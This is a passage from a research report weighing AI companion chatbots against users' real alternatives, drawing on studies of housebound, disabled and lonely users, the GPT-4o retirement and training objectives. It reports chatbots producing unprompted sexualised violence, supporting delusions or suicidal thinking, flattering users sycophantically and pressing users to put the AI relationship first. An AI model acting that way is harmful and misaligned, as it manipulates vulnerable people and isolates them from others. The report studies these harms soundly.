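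People also move into this group over time. In a study of Medicare beneficiaries that *Digital Divide* cites, 8.3 percent were homebound throughout 2011 to 2017, and another 26.2 percent became homebound during that period. Many people who are housebound now therefore had ordinary social lives a few years ago, and may still have friends from that time. They also tend to want those lives back. *Home but still engaged* (Szanton, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) found that 70 percent of homebound older adults considered visiting people important to them, and 25 percent considered attending clubs important.

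Housebound people usually have less contact with others, but few have none. In the 2022 data, homebound respondents named fewer people in their support networks than those who went out at least five days a week, but not significantly fewer than those who went out two to four days a week.

Some of the best detail on contact comes from a trial by Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*. They recruited 240 clients of a Texas branch of Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people who have trouble shopping or cooking. About 56 percent lived alone, but 78 percent had received visitors before the COVID-19 pandemic, and 58 percent still did in the summer of 2020. The researchers didn't report how often visitors came, and monthly visits would still leave many evenings empty, but most of these people were not as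 isolated as Ben.

Disabled people in general are even further from Ben's situation. A blind office worker who has a chatbot read her post aloud may see friends three evenings a week, and comparing her chatbot use with solitude would be as misleading as it is for Ana. In the survey by Silverman and colleagues, 84 percent of all participants had jobs, and disabled and nondisabled workers used AI at work for similar things. The two groups also turned to AI for therapy or mental health support at similar rates, 8.8 and 7.2 percent. The sample consisted of AI users, nearly three quarters of whom had a degree, so it probably included few housebound people. But it does show that you can infer little about what somebody would be doing without a chatbot from the fact that she is disabled.

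### Accounts from disabled users

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month. One of them, a 40-year-old American woman, has a visible disability that limits her ability to leave home. After years of this difficulty, she had settled into going out as little as she could. She valued Replika's stability because it probably wouldn't reject or leave her, as a human might. She set up one Replika as a friend and another as a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

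She also worked out a written plan with Replika for going out, under which she could text it if she needed help, and she found this very helpful. For her, the chatbot was partly a way to reach alternatives, and comparing an evening of chatting with an evening alone would leave this out.

The same woman described a role-play in which Replika suddenly produced what she called sexualised violence. She couldn't steer the conversation away from it, and she had nightmares for days. She blamed programming that she believed the Replika couldn't control, not the Replika itself.

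By her own account, she is better off with Replika than without it. She is also worse off than she would have been with a Replika that didn't produce sexualised violence unprompted. Her lack of other company doesn't excuse this and, if anything, makes it more serious. Ana would leave a chatbot as soon as an evening with it became worse than an evening with her friends, at 7. Ben has reason to stay until it becomes worse than being alone, at 3, or than the radio, at 4. A company can therefore treat Ben much worse than Ana before losing him.

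For some disabled people, company is available but tiring. A 43-year-old man who has no diagnosis but believes he is mildly autistic told Manoli and colleagues that with Replika he had no social mask to keep up. His alternative is company that takes him more effort than it takes most people, rather than solitude, so an evening with friends may rate lower for him than for Ana.

These interviews can't show how often such benefits occur. Manoli and colleagues recruited people who were still using their chatbot for hours a week, so they would have missed anyone who found Replika useless or upsetting and deleted it. Nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed.

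Silverman and colleagues also asked about AI as a therapist. Constant availability was the most common reason for trying it, at 32 percent, followed by anonymity and lower cost. One participant with physical and mental disabilities felt less judged by a bot and called the experience liberating. Another had vented about chronic illness and disability to a bot, which asked whether they had heard of the death positivity movement. This participant wrote that disabled people need "real human connection through therapy that we can't afford".

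A reply like that could easily make someone feel worse than having nobody to talk to. Four participants reported safety problems, including dieting advice for a person with an eating disorder and support for delusions or suicidal thinking. So a chatbot may be worse than nothing, even for someone who would otherwise be alone.

Among survey respondents who had tried both AI and human therapy, 43 percent found the AI less helpful and 29 percent found it more helpful. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two, or to an insurer deciding what to cover. Someone who can't afford a therapist needs to know whether AI is better than no therapy, which the survey didn't measure.

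### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a devoted following, then brought it back after complaints. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of the strongest protests came from users who said they relied on it to manage a disability. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) collected 645 responses in December 2025 through a campaign hashtag on X and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Both researchers disclose that they belonged to the campaign to keep the model and used it as an accessibility aid.

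Sixty-five percent of the GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition called the model a significant or essential accessibility aid. Among 78 autistic users, 87 percent valued being able to communicate without "translating". Three quarters expected that preparing for social situations would be harder without the model, which suggests that some of them used it to prepare for spending time with other people.

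Respondents rated their functioning and wellbeing from 1 to 10 for three periods: before they used GPT-4o, while they had stable access, and after August 2025, by which time OpenAI had begun automatically switching some conversations to other models.

| Current users | Change with stable access | Change after August 2025 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability or condition | +4.1 | −4.1 | 0 |
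| Without one | +3.0 | −3.8 | −0.8 |

If these figures are taken at face value, disabled users benefited greatly from GPT-4o and then lost about as much. Losing stable access left them worse off than keeping it would have, but about as well off as before they had GPT-4o. Users without a condition ended up somewhat worse off than when they started. A company deciding whether to withdraw a model has to consider the second column, whereas someone deciding whether to start using one should look at the whole row.

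The figures are not fully reliable, however, because people gave all three ratings at once, from memory, while campaigning to save the model. Nobody knows how they would have rated the first period at the time. People may also have started using GPT-4o during a bad spell that would have passed anyway.

Duchesne and Xu go too far when they compare the benefit with that of antidepressants. They found that how much disabled users relied on GPT-4o accounted for 8.4 percent of the variation in how much they said they had improved. This is a correlation between two of the respondents' self-assessments, whereas the antidepressant figures come from placebo-controlled trials. Their criticism of the two OpenAI and MIT studies for not measuring people's wellbeing before they began using AI is stronger. For someone with a worsening illness, an unchanged wellbeing score could mean that the chatbot is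 helping.

In the survey's main analysis of about 250 disabled users, daily hours spent with GPT-4o didn't significantly predict how much users said they had improved. This is only a little evidence on heavy use, but it fits the experiment in which people stopped using AI for two weeks and heavier users gained no more than lighter ones.

Nine in ten disabled users had looked for a replacement for GPT-4o to meet their accessibility needs, and 95 percent of those who looked found nothing adequate. The replacements Duchesne and Xu list are other AI models, such as Claude and Gemini, so for these people the alternative to GPT-4o was, in practice, another chatbot.

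Duchesne and Xu contacted disabled respondents again in early February 2026, shortly before GPT-4o was retired, and 110 replied. Three quarters said their human connections had improved while they had stable access to it, and only one said theirs had worsened. If that is accurate, it counts against the fear that chatbots cut disabled people off from others. But only half of those contacted replied, and people who had drifted from their friends might not have noticed or wanted to say so.

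Among current users with conditions, 64 percent expected the retirement to cause them severe or catastrophic harm. These were predictions, and people often misjudge how they will feel after a loss. A follow-up some months after February would be more informative, particularly if it included people who had found a replacement and left the campaign.

### ElliQ in New York, and the missing trials

New York State has supplied ElliQ, the device that Jill Smola uses, to nearly 1,000 older adults. The programme had no control group, so it can show whether people use and like the device, but not how lonely they would have been without it.

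It is hard to guess how much users' loneliness would have changed without ElliQ. In the weeklong trial by De Freitas and colleagues, people who only rated their loneliness became less lonely within days, but in the Meals on Wheels trial, people who received no calls barely changed over four weeks. If ElliQ's users resemble the second group, a large fall in loneliness would be fairly good evidence that the device helps. If they receive it just after a bereavement or a hospital stay, many would probably have felt better in time without it.

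There appears to be no controlled trial of heavy chatbot use among people who are housebound or chronically ill. Trials of lighter use tend to recruit people with very different lives. For example, one trial in *Digital bridges to social connection*, a review of digital treatments for loneliness and isolation, compared a Polish therapy chatbot called Fido with a self-help book among 68 people aged 18 to 35.

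Results from such trials may not carry over to housebound users, because some of the harm a chatbot can do depends on having company to lose. French adults who had to talk to AI about their personal lives ate more dinners alone. That kind of harm largely disappears for someone who already eats every dinner alone. Rumination, the other explanation the French researchers proposed, remains a risk for housebound users and could even be worse for them, because they have nobody to interrupt it.

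Many housebound older people couldn't easily use a chatbot, or take part in a trial of one, without help. They may lack a suitable device, an internet connection or someone to show them how it works. Somebody then has to fund and set up the chatbot for them, so it is fair to compare it with what else the same money and effort could provide.

### When isolation has a remedy

Chatbots look good compared with isolation partly because isolation is so bad. Critics can reply that isolation can often be remedied, and that treating it as the alternative excuses whoever failed to remedy it.

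The trial by Kahlon and colleagues shows that a remedy can be simple. They recruited 16 callers aged 17 to 23, nearly all of them students, and spent about two hours training them to listen and to ask about whatever the other person brought up. Each caller phoned six to nine Meals on Wheels clients on five days in the first week, then two to five times a week, as each client preferred. Most clients chose to keep getting five calls a week. A control group of 120 people had no contact with the study until the final survey four weeks later.

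| Measure (higher is worse) | Calls: before and after | No calls: before and after | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, UCLA scale (3 to 9) | 6.5 → 5.2 | 6.5 → 6.3 | Yes |
| Loneliness, De Jong scale (0 to 6) | 2.4 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 2.5 | No |
| Depression symptoms (0 to 24) | 6.3 → 4.8 | 6.2 → 6.3 | Yes |
| Anxiety symptoms (0 to 21) | 5.9 → 4.1 | 5.8 → 6.0 | Yes |

On the UCLA scale the difference was about half a standard deviation. The researchers think the two loneliness scales gave different results because the UCLA questions are more about feelings and the De Jong questions are more about how people think of their relationships. Another possibility is that people who had grown fond of a student caller gave more favorable answers. The interviewer who collected the scores didn't know who had received calls, but the participants did.

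The calls were meant to last less than ten minutes, though some ran longer. Five calls a week add up to about 50 minutes, a sixth of the time Smola spends with ElliQ in a day. Each caller received $200, or about $27 per client for the four weeks, not counting staff and phone lines. The callers also reported 34 concerns, such as safety, food or money, to Meals on Wheels staff, who followed them up.

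However, as Kahlon and colleagues had expected, the calls didn't significantly change scores on a questionnaire about contact with family and friends. Critics often complain that chatbots relieve the feeling of loneliness but leave the isolation in place, and the same is true of these calls.

Other trials suggest that phone calls can work elsewhere too. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* reports that calls from nursing students reduced loneliness and depressive symptoms among older people in Spain. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes a larger trial in Hong Kong that compared three kinds of call. Older volunteers phoned 1,151 older people who were poor and lonely, lived alone and had little access to digital technology. The calls consisted of eight half-hour sessions of friendly conversation, mindfulness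 or behavioural activation, which means planning and doing worthwhile activities.

In *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, all three groups became less lonely, but at three months the mindfulness and behavioral activation groups were less lonely than the group that had only friendly conversation. If the same holds for chatbots, one that helps a user plan a trip out, as Replika did for the woman in the interviews, may do more lasting good than one that only keeps them company. Nobody seems to have tested this with housebound people.

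None of these trials compared callers with a chatbot, so they don't show that callers are better. The closest evidence is the student trial by Li and colleagues, in which texting a fellow student reduced loneliness and chatting with Sam didn't. But the phone trials do show that whether a user "would otherwise be alone" often depends on what services exist, and that a modest programme could change it.

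Philosophers had a similar argument about care robots. Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines?*, argued that budget pressure would probably lead care providers to replace human contact with robots, even if robots could do only some of the work. They also thought it unethical to try to replace real company with an imitation. Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the Robots*, also worried about losing human contact, but thought that robots could improve older people's lives if providers introduced them carefully. New York, for example, could test the Sparrows' prediction by checking whether visits and calls from human services fall after someone receives an ElliQ.

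*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) raises a related worry about society as a whole. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the three researchers think it is more useful to ask who benefits from companions and who bears the risks than to ask whether companions are good or bad. Zhang Qiyang warned that, without safeguards, the people who most need human support would be the most exposed to harm. SmarterArticles itself describes companions as practice partners for people with plenty of company and replacements for people with little.

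A chatbot can deepen inequality without harming the people at the bottom. If it raised a well-connected person's wellbeing by 3 points and an isolated person's by 1, the gap between them would grow although both had gained. Without the chatbot, Ana would have had a 7 and Ben a 3. With it they both have a 5, so the gap closes, but half of the change comes from Ana being worse off. The claim that isolated users are the most exposed to harm needs separate evidence. Stanford HAI reported a link between intense use and poor wellbeing among people with few ties, but that doesn't show that the use harmed them.

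The critics are right that companies gain from treating isolation as fixed. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Loneliness, capability conservation, and moral patienthood*, someone who builds products in this field writes that for many lonely people the realistic alternative to an AI companion is scrolling until 4 a.m., attachment to a streamer, alcohol or nothing. That may well be true of many of them now, but the list leaves out a phone call from a student, which would cost very little to add.

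### The user's decision and the funder's

Ben can't use a service that his town doesn't run, so a successful trial in Texas doesn't help him decide whether to talk to the chatbot this evening. Towns may feel less pressure to provide visitors if lonely people make do with chatbots, but asking Ben to hold out for that reason would make him worse off in the hope of embarrassing the council. That seems a lot to ask of the person with the least. It is also unlikely to work, since nobody on the council would know he was holding out.

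The calls and the chatbot hardly compete for Ben's time. Even with five calls a week, he would have most of every day to fill, and he could use the chatbot at 2 a.m., when no student is available. Once the calls begin, he has to decide again how to spend the remaining hours, and the chatbot may be less useful to him then, or just as useful.

They do compete for the town's budget. To choose between them, the council would have to compare

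[W(calls) − W(neither)] ÷ cost of calls

with

[W(chatbot) − W(neither)] ÷ cost of chatbot

averaged over people like Ben. Kahlon and colleagues provide a reasonable estimate of the first benefit, at least for loneliness over four weeks. For housebound people the second is missing, because New York's programme has nobody in the "neither" group. A trial could estimate both by randomly assigning housebound people to calls, a chatbot, both or neither. The "both" group matters because a chatbot might make the calls less valuable, or might give people something to talk about when the phone rings. Such a trial would also need to last much longer than four weeks and to measure human contact as well as loneliness.

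Some people will turn down human help. Kahlon and colleagues reached 296 of the people whom Meals on Wheels referred and enrolled 240 of them. Nine people dropped out of the calls, seven of them within the first two days. A call from the town may not help someone who dislikes talking to strangers or finds speech exhausting. A funder who wants to help these people has to ask what they would accept, which could be a text message, a lift to a friend's house or a better chatbot.

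The council also has to decide who gets a caller first. If it ranks people by how lonely they feel, a chatbot that makes Ben feel less lonely will move him down the list, and he could lose a human caller as a result. The council can avoid this by ranking people by how much contact they have with other people.

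## How chatbot use can change a person's alternatives

So far this report has assumed that Ana has friends to see and Ben has nobody, regardless of how either of them uses a chatbot. Over a year, that may change. Ana's friends may stop inviting her if she keeps saying she is busy, and Ben may work up the nerve to call somebody.

Suppose Ana has spent every evening for a year with her chatbot, and these evenings rate 5. If she had never started, she would still be spending her evenings with friends, and they would rate 7. If she stopped today, she would find company one evening in four, because some friends have drifted away. The other evenings, spent alone, would rate 3, so her average would be 4 (a quarter of 7 plus three quarters of 3).

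W(continuing) − W(stopping today) = 5 − 4 = +1

W(continuing) − W(never started) = 5 − 7 = −2

The gain of 1 matters to Ana when she decides what to do this week, and to a company about to withdraw the model she uses. Ana can't act on the loss of 2, because she can't undo the past year, but it matters to anyone in the position she was in a year ago, and to a regulator or court asking what the app has done to her.

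A company has a reason to quote the first figure. If Ana had lost all her friends because of its chatbot, stopping would rate 3, and the gain from continuing would rise to 2. So the more a chatbot isolates its users, the better continuing looks compared with stopping.

The 4 may also describe only the first few months. If Ana stopped and her friends took six months to come back, she would be 1 point worse off for those six months and 2 points better off afterwards, so she would break even after nine months. If they have moved to other cities, she might never break even. She could also see friends on the one evening in four when they are free and use the chatbot on the rest, which would average 5.5 and be better than either continuing or stopping.

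Using the chatbot could instead have improved Ben's alternatives. For example, it might have given him the confidence to phone an old friend now and then, so that his evenings without the chatbot would now average 4 instead of 3.

| Person | Never started | Continuing | Stopping today | Continuing against never starting | Continuing against stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 4 | −2 | +1 |
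| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 | +2 | +1 |

If Ana and Ben both stopped using the chatbot, an observer would see the same one-point drop in each, even though the chatbot led Ana to lose friends and helped Ben regain one. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks made this kind of comparison, between continuing and stopping. Trials that give newcomers a chatbot come closer to comparing use with never starting, but four weeks is hardly long enough for someone to lose friends.

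### Time taken from other people

A chatbot can most directly shrink a person's alternatives by filling the hours she would have spent with other people. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman stopped joining calls with her friends and texted her companion every night until she fell asleep. Her friends also lost that time with her, and people may stop calling a friend who is absent often enough.

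Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement over a much longer period than any of the trials. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensely people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how willing they were to confide in them. In the second survey, the researchers also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

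People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The table gives the estimates in standard deviations.

| Involvement with chatbots | Link with time in person | Link with wellbeing through time in person | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
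| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Willingness to confide | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The third column is the product of two links. For intensity, −0.17 times about 0.14 (the link between time spent with others in person and wellbeing) is roughly −0.02, which is tiny.

In every row of Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced time in person accounts for less than a third of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The rest of the link is not statistically significant, but the estimates don't support the abstract's claim that this reduction mainly explains the link.

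The survey also cannot establish that chatbot use replaced time in person. The researchers asked about time in person only once, in the same survey as current chatbot use, so selection could explain the results. To check how much the timing mattered, they simulated chatbot use between the two surveys by combining people's answers from each. The link with wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. That could mean recent use matters most, but we would also expect this pattern if people who had recently become unhappy were using chatbots more.

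The survey also can't show how users would have fared if they had never started. Everyone had used Character.AI for over a month before the first survey, and half had used it for over a year, so some may have already lost touch with friends by then. People with higher wellbeing and people who used it more intensely were both less likely to answer again. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure.

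The better evidence for displacement still comes from the French trial and the experiment in which people stopped using AI. People in that experiment saw more of others within two weeks of stopping, which is also mildly encouraging because it suggests that an average user can get some human contact back.

The survey also gives some evidence about how habits develop. People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial level of companionship use. But heavy involvement isn't always permanent. Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

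### When human company feels like more effort

Ana could keep all her friends and still lose something if she came to rate an evening with them below a 7. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a sycophantic chatbot, one that affirms whatever the user already thinks.

In one experiment, 592 adults described a personal problem and named the friend, relative or partner they would normally take it to. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss it with either the sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Compared with the neutral chatbot's users, the sycophantic chatbot's users afterwards expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about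 the problem enough (by 0.26). The effects were small, and the researchers did not check whether people then called their confidants, though feeling that they had talked enough would be a natural reason not to.

A longer experiment randomly assigned 1,364 adults to one of three kinds of chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others, but human company compared less favorably with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, while those with the sycophantic chatbot did so by only 0.13.

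If the chatbot's flattery lowers Ana's rating of an evening with friends from 7 to 6.8, comparing the chatbot with her friends as she now finds them gives a loss of 1.8 instead of 2. The chatbot looks slightly less harmful because it has made the alternative worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues found differences between two chatbots, so their results are more useful to a developer deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot than to Ana deciding whether to use one. They also chose topics where agreement might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary conversations might have less effect. They found no sign that the main effects were stronger in people with weaker social networks. When another 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best.

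A month of personal conversations with a chatbot also seems to change whom people want to talk to. In the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial, some people had to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT. Their preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 percent, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent (Shi, Fang and colleagues, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, 2026). Neither preference changed much among people who discussed impersonal topics. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift.

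Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that choosing something once makes a person more likely to choose it again. But they measured what participants said they would prefer, not whom they later talked to. Some participants may have learned that ChatGPT was better at such conversations than they had expected. Learning this would harm them only if they then neglected people they would later need.

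Some companion chatbots encourage users to neglect other relationships. Young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to have their own needs, which made users feel responsible for comforting them. The companions also urged users to put the relationship first. A user who feels guilty about leaving her companion alone has another reason to stay home.

### Practice, confidence and a steadier mood

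The woman who stopped joining calls with her friends also told Chen and Hiniker that her companion had been "a trial run" for human relationships. It had given her pep talks about how funny and clever she was. When she started college that autumn, she approached people she would otherwise have felt too awkward to talk to, and made many good friends. If she is right about the cause, the summer of texting reduced her contact with old friends but also helped her make new ones. But most people make friends when they start college, whether or not they have used a companion.

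Other participants described learning skills. One woman used to hide her anger at her boyfriend until she exploded, and said the chatbot had taught her to speak up sooner. Another, who grew up in a family where people lashed out, said she had become calmer and more patient when someone lashed out at her. But she also found it harder to comfort friends in distress, because she had got used to being comforted. People who practise talking about their own feelings with a chatbot get very little practice at looking after anyone else's.

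By steadying a person's mood, a chatbot can also help them spend time with other people the same day. A 20-year-old autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that when he has a meltdown, his family tells him to use Kindroid, his companion app. He goes to his room, talks to it for about 20 minutes, and then rejoins them in the living room. It would be wrong to count those 20 minutes as time taken from his family, because the app helps him return to them.

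Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The word-game trial, which did have a comparison group, found no significant difference in social health after three weeks of Replika, though confidence may take longer to affect someone's friendships.

After interviewing 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that people's experiences diverge so much because a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. This fits someone whose worries grow as she goes over them every night, but it fits less well with people who start in despair and get better.

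### Loneliness as a signal

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, worries about what will happen if chatbots make people less lonely. Pereira (2025), in *In the News*, summarises Bloom's July 2025 *New Yorker* essay, which compares loneliness to "a toothache of the soul". A toothache is unpleasant, but it gets people to the dentist. In Metacast's *Will AI cure loneliness?*, the podcast host David Eagleman attributes to Bloom the argument that the pain of loneliness pushes people to make themselves understood and to repair broken bonds, so if a chatbot removes the pain, people may stop making the effort.

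If this is right, Ana's chatbot would do the most damage on the evenings when it comforted her best, because relief from loneliness causes the loss of company. We therefore can't treat the relief and the loss as separate effects and add them up.

Bloom's second argument is about growth. In the 2025 *Nautilus* interview "What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?", he says that people benefit from friends who disagree with them and don't want to hear every story. He worries that flattering chatbots could do real psychological damage, particularly to the young.

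A problem with the signal argument is that it applies to anything comforting. Radio plays also dull loneliness, but few people think Ben should give up the radio so that he suffers enough to go and find friends. Bloom could plausibly reply that a chatbot dulls loneliness far more effectively because it answers back. But in the word-game trial, people who had used Replika for a week or two wanted company more than those who had played Wordle did, which we would not expect if Replika had switched off the signal.

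Loneliness doesn't always push people towards others. Someone who feels like a burden may avoid her friends because she is lonely, and some relief from a chatbot might lead her to call them.

Bloom makes an exception for some isolated people. He asks Nautilus readers to imagine being 80 and having dementia, with no family visiting and nobody willing to talk. A chatbot would listen for hours, however often someone in that position repeated themselves, and he thinks it would make them much happier. The exception follows from his argument, because pain that prompts people to act doesn't help someone who can't do anything about its cause.

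### How far the exception reaches

Most isolated people aren't in that position. Someone who breaks a hip, for example, might be unable to see friends for three months. Suppose a chatbot raises the value of her evenings from 3 points to 5. If the habit then keeps her at home after she recovers, her evenings are worth 5 points instead of the 7 she would get from going out. She gains 2 points an evening while she is housebound and loses 2 afterwards, so she is worse off overall only if the habit outlasts the injury by more than three months.

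Some people do stop when they no longer need the chatbot. One woman in the study by Chen and Hiniker started an AI relationship after a breakup, began to see more of her friends, and deleted the app about two months later. Others find it harder to stop. Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with their AI companion, and five of those seven later went back. So for someone whose isolation will end, the signal argument is a good reason to check after recovery whether she is seeing people again, but not to refuse her a chatbot now.

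Online friends also narrow the exception. A woman who can't leave her bed but belongs to a lively group chat can act on her loneliness by sending a message. If she tells the chatbot about her day instead, she may lose touch with the group, just as Ana lost touch with her friends. Zhang and colleagues would have missed this loss because they asked only about time in person. But at 3 a.m., when the group is asleep, using the chatbot doesn't replace contact with them, and the same is true for Ana and her friends. The exception seems to depend less on how isolated someone is than on whether she could contact anybody at that hour.

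Even in Bloom's example, a chatbot could change the user's alternatives by changing what his carers do. A man with dementia may be unable to do anything about his loneliness, but his daughter can, if she notices it. If a chatbot keeps him cheerful, she may feel less need to visit, and he would lose company through a decision he had no part in. She may instead find him easier to be with and stay longer. To find out which happens, someone would have to record her visits as well as his mood.

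### Lonnie DiNello

The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her ‘beautiful little AI family’ changed everything*, published in November 2025, describes a woman whose alternatives grew in one part of her life and shrank in another. Lonnie DiNello, who is 48 and lives in Connecticut, had been severely depressed for months. One Saturday in December 2024, she was still in bed at 6 p.m. She wanted to contact friends but didn't because she was afraid of overwhelming them, so her loneliness wasn't working as the signal Bloom describes. She talked to ChatGPT, and its suggestions included reaching out to friends.

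Over the following year she built a family of ChatGPT characters, including three boyfriends and a young son, and talked to them every day, sometimes for hours. Her social life became busier than it had been in years. An old friend told The Boston Globe that they talked as much as before, but the conversations were now mostly positive and he worried about her less. After she fell out with another friend, one of the characters told her that humans are messy but capable of tenderness, and she got back in touch with the friend and made up.

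Her chatbot use had the opposite effect on dating. In October 2025 she deleted her Tinder account after asking herself whether she wanted to look for someone to spend the evening with or be with her AI family, who would make her feel loved before she went to sleep. On any one evening, the AI family may well have been the better choice, since she associated dating with feeling abandoned. But a person who chooses it every evening won't meet a partner, and that spring she had told one of her AI boyfriends that she probably needed a human being.

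Judging the overall effect would require weighing a possible partner against the friendships she already has, and knowing how she would have fared without ChatGPT. She might have improved anyway, since she had therapy throughout and a depression that is at its worst in December often lifts by summer.

Her case also suggests that stopping might be harmful. Her characters ran on GPT-4o, and by late September 2025 OpenAI was sending some of her messages to a newer model that seemed colder to her. That autumn she struggled with her coursework again, and her eating disorder began to return. Losing her companions as she knew them may explain this, but so may the season, or her having come off antidepressants earlier in the year under a psychiatrist's supervision.

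In a late-summer letter, a therapist who had been treating DiNello described her as calmer and more hopeful, and said the task now was to make the AI family complement her connections with real people rather than replace them. That became more urgent when OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, after which she would still have the friends she had kept or won back.

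## How training objectives build in a comparison

DiNello's therapist wanted her AI family to complement her connections with real people rather than replace them. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with much the same aim. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample reply to a user who prefers AIs to people, in which the chatbot says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". But the therapist knew which people DiNello had in her life, while a developer has to choose one way of training for millions of users it knows very little about.

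Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further using scores for the replies it writes. The scores come from a person, another model or a record of what users did. This training makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. Whoever designs the score decides what a reply must be better than to count as good, usually without thinking of this as a judgement about harm.

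| Training objective | What the developer scores | What it is compared with | What nobody observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of paired replies | Which of two replies a rater prefers | The other reply | How the user's life goes after either reply |
| Engagement | Messages, minutes or return visits | Less use | What the user would have done with the time |
| Graders for emotional reliance | Whether a reply follows a written guide | The guide's ideal reply, which often assumes a life with other people in it | Whether this user has other people |
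| Measured wellbeing | Answers to a questionnaire | The user's past, or an average user | How this user would have fared without the chatbot |

A chatbot can also encourage attachment even if no one scored attachment during training. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025), Joanne Jang of OpenAI described model behaviour as a mixture of explicit design decisions and the ways those decisions generalise, intended or not.

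### Ratings of paired replies

A rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two replies have equal scores, raters pick each one half the time. If one scores a point higher, they pick it 73 percent of the time. These percentages depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change them.

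Now imagine an ideal rater who knows everything about Ben and scores each reply by how much better off it leaves him than some alternative *c*, such as sitting alone. The gap between the scores is

[W(A) − W(c)] − [W(B) − W(c)] = W(A) − W(B)

Because the alternative cancels out, even this rater can tell the developer only which reply is better for Ben, not whether he would be better off closing the app. That is fine if the developer just wants to choose between replies. It becomes a problem when somebody cites high ratings as evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.

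Real raters also judge too early. If reply A leads Ana to cancel dinner with a friend, the person who preferred A never finds out. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, note that developers typically collect preferences in single interactions, which is "precisely the time horizon where relationship-seeking AI appears most appealing". Their trial, described below, gives some idea of how much the timing matters.

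### Engagement

An engagement score treats more use as better. Knox and colleagues list engagement objectives among the causes of harmful traits in AI companions. Their example is XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, which its makers explicitly optimised for engagement metrics.

An extra hour of chatting benefits a person by the value of that hour minus the value of the hour it replaces. An engagement score adds the same amount for every hour, which would be right only if this difference were always the same. Ana's evening with the chatbot leaves her two points worse off than the evening it replaced, and Ben's leaves him two points better off, but both add the same amount to the score.

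The problem gets worse as training continues, because the hours of use that are easiest to justify are already taken. Ben already spends his whole evening with the chatbot, so a developer who wants more hours has to get them from his sleep or from people like Ana, who have something else to do.

Engagement scores give some evidence of what users prefer. If Ana stays for an hour, she gives up more than she would by clicking a thumbs-up, and adults usually know what they enjoy. But Knox and colleagues distinguish serving what a person wants now from serving what she wants to want, and give the example of handing a cigarette to somebody who is trying to quit. A companion that pleads with Ben whenever he says goodnight would also increase the time he spends chatting while making his evening worse.

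None of this shows that other companies train on engagement. A company may track how many minutes people spend with its chatbot without ever using that data in training. But it could still get a similar result by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one people use most.

### Graders for emotional reliance

Some developers now score the opposite tendency. In October 2025 OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT handles three kinds of sensitive conversation, including those involving emotional reliance on AI. For emotional reliance, it distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", wellbeing or obligations.

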